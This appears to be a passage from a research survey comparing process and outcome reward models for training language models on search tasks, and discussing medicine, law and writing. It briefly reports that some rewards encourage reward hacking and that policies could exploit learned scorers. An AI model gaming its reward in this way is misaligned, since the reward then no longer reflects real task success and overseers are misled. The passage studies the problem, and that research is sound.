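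There is better evidence that scorers built for mathematics measure the wrong thing in other domains. Kim and colleagues sampled up to 128 attempts at each question from three search benchmarks and used several PRMs to choose among them. With Qwen's mathematics PRM, the chosen answers got worse as the number of attempts grew, and were often worse than those chosen by majority voting. The researchers conclude that the PRM gave high scores to plausible reasoning that the documents didn't support.

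VersaPRM declined in the same way, even though it was trained on several domains. When the PRMs' scores were used only to weight votes, the word-overlap score on HotpotQA, another multi-hop benchmark, was 59.5 with Kim and colleagues' own PRM, 54.6 with a plain majority vote and 53.9 with VersaPRM. A scorer for search therefore seems to need training in comparing claims with evidence, not just wider subject knowledge.

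Uncertain outcomes are a third difficulty, and they affect both kinds of reward. In the LeTS experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.6% on exact match, but a judge model accepted 53.8% of its answers. Many of the extra answers were presumably right but worded differently. Zhang and colleagues used word overlap as a reward instead of exact match, which earlier work had found to encourage reward hacking. But word overlap can give wrong answers partial credit. If the reference is "New York City", the answer "New Jersey" scores 0.4 because both contain the word "New".

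Such mistakes spread to the step scores when a method calculates those scores from final answers, as ReasonRAG and FactAgent do. A search that found the right document can lose credit because the policy worded its answer unexpectedly. Judging each step against the documents avoids this dependence but introduces the judge's own errors. When Kim and colleagues compared their labels with those of a stronger model on 500 samples, the kappa was 0.61, which is substantial but far from perfect agreement.

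### Medicine, law and open-ended writing

No published experiment in these fields seems to compare outcome and process rewards by training otherwise identical policies. The closest evidence is Lee and colleagues' comparison of scorers across 14 domains, in which the scorers only chose among finished answers. Among scorers that give only a number, PRMs and ORMs did about equally well. Among those that write out their reasoning before judging, the PRM was not competitive, and the ORM was the most robust of all the scorers.

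Researchers could compare process and outcome rewards in medicine using examination questions, which have answer keys. Clinical results would be a much worse outcome reward, because a patient may recover despite a bad decision or die despite a good one. That makes checking the reasoning more attractive, but an expert would have to judge many of the steps.

In law, a checker could confirm that a cited case exists and supports the claim, much as PRO-Step checks a step against documents. The conclusion is harder to score because competent lawyers can disagree about it. Open-ended writing usually has no verifier, so a comparison there would be between two learned scorers, one for the finished text and one for the steps. A policy could exploit either.

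Even in the fields that have been studied, these experiments rarely measure legibility. LeTS makes the model's output shorter, and Zhu and colleagues reward derivations in a fixed form, but neither guarantees that a person can follow the result more easily. FactAgent's list of facts looks promising for human oversight, since a reader could compare each fact with its source. A study could test this by timing people as they look for unsupported claims, once with the list and once with the full search history.
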